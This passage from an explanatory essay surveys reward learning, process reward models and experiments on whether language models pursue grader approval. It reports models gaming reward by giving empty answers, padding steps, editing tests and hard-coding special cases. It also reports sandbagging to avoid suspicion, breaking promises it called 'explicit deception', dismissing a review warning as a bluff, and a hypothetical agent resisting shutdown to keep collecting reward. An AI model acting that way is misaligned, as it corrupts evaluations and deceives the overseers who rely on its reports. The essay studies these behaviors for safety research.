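But people also consider where a clip ends. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a robot on a grid whose only goal is to reach a treasure. Suppose neither of two clips reaches the treasure, but one ends closer to it. Both have a true reward of 0, so under the formula people should choose each half the time. If they choose the closer one 88% of the time, the program estimates that ending closer adds about 2 to the reward.

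Marklund and colleagues prove that this can completely conflate reward with value. They assume that people judge a clip by its reward plus the value of its last state, and that each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting point. With enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant. In the website example, the program would assign 18.6 to having the site offline and 19.8 to a completed repair, relative to looking for a fault. An agent trained on these rewards would leave the site offline. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, which may be no safer.

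Borja Ibarz and colleagues saw something similar in 2018 when they trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, and one agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. In *Private Eye*, an agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding, without catching the suspect. These experiments support the prediction that an artificial agent can get stuck at an intermediate step when it receives reward for that step.

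A more worrying case is so far hypothetical. If people prefer clips in which an agent takes steps toward shutting itself down, the learned reward function may reward those steps. The agent could then keep itself running to continue collecting that reward.

As a possible remedy, Van Roy describes including the value of the last state in the formula and learning both reward and value from the choices. The program could then attribute a preference for the closer clip to value. Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate reward from value perfectly, and in their example a small remaining error can be enough to cause the problem.

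### Scoring each step of reasoning

A language model can get step-by-step rewards from a *process reward model*, a second model that judges each step of a solution. The second model can learn from human judgments, but these are expensive to collect. One widely used dataset has 800,000 human labels for only 12,000 math problems.

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) avoided human labels by having a language model check every step 16 times and taking the majority verdict. They trained a process reward model on these verdicts and used it with GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems. The trained model solved an average of 47.4% of problems across six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model trained with GRPO and rewarded for matching the known answers. The lead was about the same when they averaged 16 attempts at each problem.

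However, this is not evidence that rewarding steps helps. The process reward model checked each step, but only its final yes-or-no verdict counted as reward, so every token in a solution got the same advantage, as in ordinary GRPO.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) rewarded intermediate steps directly in *Stop Summation*, using a scorer trained on the 800,000 human labels. The main benefit was faster training. On one benchmark, models with step rewards needed only about 30% as many training updates to reach the same accuracy as a model rewarded for correct answers. After training, a 7-billion-parameter math model averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks with step rewards alone and 48.3% with answer rewards alone.

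### Empty answers and endless steps

Models trained on step scores often learn to raise their scores instead of solving the problem. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) trained models on only these scores. The scores became nearly perfect while accuracy stagnated, and about 43% of the increase in scores came from changes in style.

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, models rewarded only by step scores eventually gave empty answers or wrote things like "Thank you." The scorer rates each step using only the text up to that point, so it didn't mark down a polite opening even when no solution followed.

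*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found similar empty or nonsensical answers, but they appeared much later when the scorer had learned without human labels. The experimenters then used that scorer's labels to train another in the ordinary supervised way, and these answers disappeared. So the human labels, rather than supervised training, seem to have made the scorer trained on human labels easier to fool.

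Rahman and colleagues found that models also exploited the way the reward counted steps. In one version, 40% of the reward depended on the share of steps judged correct and 60% on the final verdict. If one of four steps is wrong, the agent gets 0.30 for its steps. If it splits the three correct steps into nine, it gets 0.36 for the same reasoning. The model used 19 steps on one problem early in training and 39 later, spreading simple additions over several lines.

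Another version divided each step's score by the number of steps, and the model learned to put its whole solution into a single step. Cheng and colleagues saw the same result when they subtracted a baseline that penalized longer solutions.

Models could exploit the final verdict too. When Rahman and colleagues didn't restrict the format of answers, models attempted the assigned problem and then added an unrelated one they could already solve. The reward model scored the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. Requiring exactly one answer, with nothing after it, prevented this.

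### Combining the scores

Cheng and colleagues blame much of the trouble on adding step scores together. Their models' solutions often began with steps that planned the work, which the scorer liked, and continued with steps that did the work and could be wrong. Suppose a solution has three planning steps with a score of 1 each, followed by two faulty steps with scores of −0.7 and −0.3. In the usual method, each step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later ones. The alternative is to use only the lowest score in the solution, and to give no credit or blame to steps after it:

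| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.7 |
| Plan 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.7 |
| Plan 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.7 |
| First faulty step | −0.7 | −1 | −0.7 |
| Second faulty step | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards strengthens early planning and weakens the attempt to solve the problem, so the model learns to plan without solving anything. It also rewards length, because ten planning steps that earn 1 each add up to 10, while the minimum reward among them is still 1.

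With sums, training collapsed after about 25 updates, and the model became less accurate than before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates, but the empty answers appeared at about 270. Using the minimum doesn't prevent this exploit because an answer with a single harmless step has no bad step to lower its minimum.

Cheng and colleagues got their best results by also rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems. This prevented the empty answers and raised the math model's average from 49.3% to 53.3%. Nearly all of the increase came from one small benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. But two other models also did best with the combined rewards, by 2 to 3 percentage points.

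Rahman and colleagues compared four ways of using their reward model, on three of the benchmarks:

| Use of the step judgments | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Only the final verdict counts | 41.1% |
| Share of correct steps counts for 40% of the reward | Lowest accuracy of the four, with ever more steps |
| Step scores, divided by the number of steps, count for 20% of the advantage | 41.2%, but collapses into one step without a penalty |
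| Judgments can only cancel credit or blame | 44.0%, but adds ever more steps without a penalty |

Selective Advantage, the most accurate method, does not penalize correct steps in failed solutions or reward wrong steps in successful ones. Its judgments of individual steps never add reward of their own, so the method is closer to better credit assignment than to a bonus. Its lead in accuracy is tentative because two of the three benchmarks have only 30 problems each.

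A trainer can also make step rewards depend on the final result. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes Posterior-GRPO, a code-generation method that rewards good reasoning only if the finished program runs correctly. Under this rule, the coding agent couldn't earn anything by reopening a file without ever repairing the bug. If each reopening earned a bonus, though, the agent might still reopen the file many times before a successful repair, so the trainer would also have to cap the total bonus. And if the agent edited the tests to make them pass, it would receive the step rewards as well as the final reward.

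## Whether trained language models pursue reward itself

A model that learned to write empty answers because they scored well may not represent its grader, since reward could have strengthened those answers directly. To test the two views of acquired goals on language models, researchers need to know whether a model represents its grader and uses that representation to decide what to do.

The coding agent might notice that hidden tests will score its repair and still fix the bug as it would have anyway. It might instead change the repair to suit what it thinks the tests reward. Or it might value a high score for its own sake. Researchers have plenty of evidence that models notice graders and good evidence that some act on beliefs about them, but almost none on whether any model values a grader's approval for its own sake.

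### Noticing the grader

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed OpenAI's o3 through a stretch of reinforcement learning before any safety training. They looked for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given. On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming in general also became more common on hard engineering tasks.

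More of this reasoning didn't always mean worse behavior. In one test, the model fills in a survey about its ambitions and then gives a safety board a copy, which it can falsify. As training went on, the model considered more theories about what the test rewarded, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

Later safety training had mixed effects. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of attempts, and misbehavior from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In ordinary use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

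A model can also register a grader without writing about it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from system cards, the reports developers publish about tests of their models. For Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward*, Anthropic says the model's better recognition of tests did not affect its behavior.

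Anthropic's next system card, for Claude Fable 5, contains stronger evidence. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in coding environments with easily exploited graders, the model showed hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes and exploited the grader in 6%. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so the representation was affecting its behavior.

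Some models have also clearly acted against the grading process. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. Claude Mythos Preview obtained the correct answers to a task without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." These cases show that models can act on beliefs about who is checking, but they don't show how much of the models' ordinary behavior depends on those beliefs.

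### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and they designed an experiment to measure it. A grader usually rewards what the user or developer wants, so the experimenters had to create a conflict between the two.

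When a prompt describes a conflict between grader and user, models tend to treat it as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one trial and wrote the code the user would prefer. The experimenters therefore used *synthetic document finetuning*, in which a model learns to predict the text of thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, all written as if some false claim were true. One set is written as if OpenAI's automatic graders favored list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, over ordinary loops. The documents describe what graders reward but never how a model responds, so the model has no behavior to copy.

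A single new belief turned out to be hard to interpret. In an early trial, the experimenters took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that EU law required list comprehensions. The model began to write them because it reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law. A model might similarly conclude that users like whatever graders like. The final procedure rules this out by teaching two opposing preferences at once:

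1. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader favors comprehensions and users favor loops.
2. A second copy trains on documents in which the preferences are the other way around.
3. Both copies write programs for the same tasks, without any reward.
4. The experimenters subtract the second copy's rate of comprehensions from the first copy's.

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. If the documents had only made comprehensions more familiar, both copies would use them equally often and the gap would be 0.

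Each copy read about 9,200 documents, half for each side. The experimenters repeated the procedure with two other style choices (quotation marks and error handling). They also replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law, and ran comparisons that left out the grader.

To check the method, they trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one each to please the grader, users and the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favored the party that the copy was trained to please. On three other kinds of task, the copy trained to please users still slightly favored the grader, though less than the original model did. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change between two versions of a model than at establishing which party a single model favors.

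### The trend during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3 from the same training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested each copy on 14 kinds of coding task, with about 300 programs per kind. On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the first checkpoint to the last, whichever party opposed the grader.

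The table gives the estimated probability that the gap grew. A value near 0.5 means the data favor neither direction, and a low value means the gap probably shrank.

| Task | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding after a promise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
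| Longer programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Comparisons without the grader changed less, although one of them, users against EU law, also had a probability of 0.980.

These figures account only for chance differences between the sampled programs. The experimenters trained each copy once, and all four checkpoints come from a single training run, so another run might not show the trend. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates stayed between 82% and 86%. This suggests that results vary little between runs, but any two repeats shared more than 80% of their documents, so the range may understate the variation.

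The later checkpoints also recalled the documents more often while they worked, which could widen the gap without any change in what the model pursues. The experimenters therefore considered only attempts where the model correctly recalled a preference from the documents. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each opponent. But on each of ten tasks, this restriction left at most 1.1% of the first checkpoint's attempts, so the result is based on little data.

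Another possibility is that a later checkpoint associates coding more strongly with graders, and so with whatever style the documents connect with graders. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is even more closely tied to coding, but they have not yet done so. The trend is fairly convincing, but it is less certain that a growing drive to please the grader explains all of it.

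### Honesty that depends on the grader

Quotation marks hardly matter, so the experimenters also taught copies of the first and last checkpoints about honesty. They taught half of the copies that the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. They taught the other half that the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished.

In the test, the model needs a certain editing tool to finish a program. To get the necessary permissions, it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, over about 300 attempts in each case:

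| What the grader rewards, according to the documents | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap is 16 points at the first checkpoint and 78 at the last. In one attempt, the last checkpoint's reasoning included both the leadership's view that broken commitments are failures and the conclusion that the unit tests would fail if the model kept its commitment. The model used the tool anyway, and its reasoning described this as "explicit deception."

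The last checkpoint broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents about finishing the task didn't make an honest model dishonest. The big change came when the model believed that honesty would score well. It had usually broken its promise, but with that belief it kept it 91% of the time. A developer who saw only those attempts could easily have concluded that the model valued honesty.

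A second test, in which the model can falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result. However, the documents described situations much like the one in the promise test, so the effect may be smaller when the model has to work out how a preference applies.

### When learned cheating spreads

Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to exploit rewards, based on the open models gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Both had trained on coding tasks that rewarded passing unit tests, and had learned to edit the tests. If they had learned only to do that, documents about loops and comprehensions should have affected them no more than they affected the original models.

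| Model | Average gap before learning to cheat | Average gap after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures are for comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over the grader's three opponents, with about 1,000 programs per copy. The gaps generally grew on the other tasks and features too. This supports the prediction that rewarding one kind of cheating can make a model more responsive to graders in general, at least in these two models.

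The amount of cheating didn't correspond to the size of the gap. After the document training, the cheating version of Kimi still edited the tests in 13% of attempts at a task with an impossible test, compared with 0% for the original Kimi. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b edited them in only 2%, the same as the original. But the cheating version made the impossible test pass in 39% of attempts, compared with 16% for the original, typically by writing a special case into the program. Kimi may have learned a narrower routine, and gpt-oss-120b something more like satisfying the grader by whatever means work. Researchers at Redwood Research had the same impression from watching the two models train. But the documents were about OpenAI, which may have little relevance to Kimi, so its small gap could also reflect a weakness in the measurement.

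Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found that training on open reward hacking increased misaligned behavior on unrelated prompts. Inoculation prompting, which means openly requesting the exploit during training, reduced this behavior but didn't always prevent it.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of MacDiarmid's tests on o3 and found no misaligned behavior. They also found no sign that o3 had adopted a malicious persona. Their results are compatible with MacDiarmid's because o3 rarely succeeded in exploiting its rewards during the period they studied, so it had little cheating to generalize from. A forum discussion of their study offers another possible reason. When o3 misbehaved, it often rationalized the misbehavior as what the developers wanted. This might work like an inoculation prompt that the model writes for itself, though that is only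 a conjecture so far.

### Habits that ignore the evidence

A model can exploit rewards without thinking about them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives the example of a model that marks every difficult test to be skipped. Reward could have strengthened this habit because skipped tests don't fail. The model would keep skipping tests even if it learned that the grader had started penalizing this, at least until further training weakened the habit.

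The 2026 essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that much of the misbehavior people see in daily use comes from "reward-instilled reflexes" rather than "flexible reward-pursuit." Its example is Claude Opus, which tends to present its work as more successful than it is. Users can easily get the model to acknowledge that they dislike this, but they can hardly get it to stop. A model that was trying to satisfy the user, or a judge acting for the user, should change its behavior when it learns what the user wants. The essay concludes that training has left the model with an urge that no longer serves any goal.

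A model that makes confident claims regardless of what the user wrote resembles a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it would now refuse. This behavior also fits shard theory, but the evidence comes from everyday experience, not a controlled comparison. A reward-seeker could do the same if it believed that its grader rewarded confident claims whatever the user wrote. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could use documents to teach the model that its grader penalizes such claims. A flexible reward-seeker should then stop making them, while a model acting on reflex should continue.

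One of the researchers behind the contrastive experiment responded to the essay by saying that models do adapt to what they think the grader wants. The essay's author already agreed with this and was arguing that the same model may do so in some settings and act out of habit in others. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. Their tasks were mostly short programming exercises, which are more like reinforcement learning tasks than a long conversation with a user is.

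### Approval as a means or an end

Even a large gap doesn't show why a model sides with the grader. The model may value approval for its own sake, or it may want approval so that developers won't retrain it. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* shows how hard the two are to tell apart. The experimenters asked for, say, an even number, while a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded odd ones. Late in its training, o3 followed the grader more often than it had earlier, and more often than the version OpenAI released after safety training. It did so even when the experimenters wrote the hint in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. It sometimes still followed the grader after they warned that people would review every such case, and in one attempt it decided that the warning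 was a bluff.

One commenter argued that only a model interested in its immediate reward would misbehave so openly, since a schemer would behave well to avoid retraining. The reply was that o3 had not yet been through safety training, so nothing had taught it that open misbehavior had bad consequences. A schemer might also have come to follow a simple rule of seeking reward, without thinking each time about what the reward was for.

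Redwood Research's honest tests, which offer a model control over its own reward, are meant to show whether the model pursues reward itself. They would be hard to use on this version of o3 because it responded to almost any question about reward with long speculation about what the questioner really wanted.

### What conditioned reinforcement explains

Money affects people's behavior in many situations because it has been paired with many kinds of reward. Psychologists call such a stimulus a *generalized conditioned reinforcer*. A grader's approval is similarly paired with reward for a language model, whether the task is fixing a bug or solving an equation. If approval became a reinforcer of this kind, that would help explain why o3 increasingly sided with the grader over training, and why it did so in many different tasks.

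This is only an inference, and its weakness is that the model never encounters approval directly, as a rat encounters a light. It encounters only signs of approval, such as passing tests, and its own thoughts about the grader. GRPO can strengthen those thoughts directly, without approval gaining any value.

Simple chaining can't explain the effect of the documents, because it changes the value of a response only when the learner makes that response. The copies of o3 changed their behavior after reading about graders, even though they received no reward for double quotes or kept promises while reading. The models seem to have combined a new fact about the grader with an existing tendency to do what graders reward.

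Rats can do something similar in a devaluation test, but that test changes the value of the food, whereas the documents changed which actions earn approval. Making approval worthless would be closer to devaluation. Experimenters could train a model on documents in which developers delete every score without reading it, so that scores no longer affect training or deployment. Other documents would describe a style the grader prefers, on a point where the model has no existing habit. A model that wants approval only for its consequences should ignore this preference, while one that values approval for its own sake should still follow it, much as Parkinson and colleagues' rats kept working for their cue.
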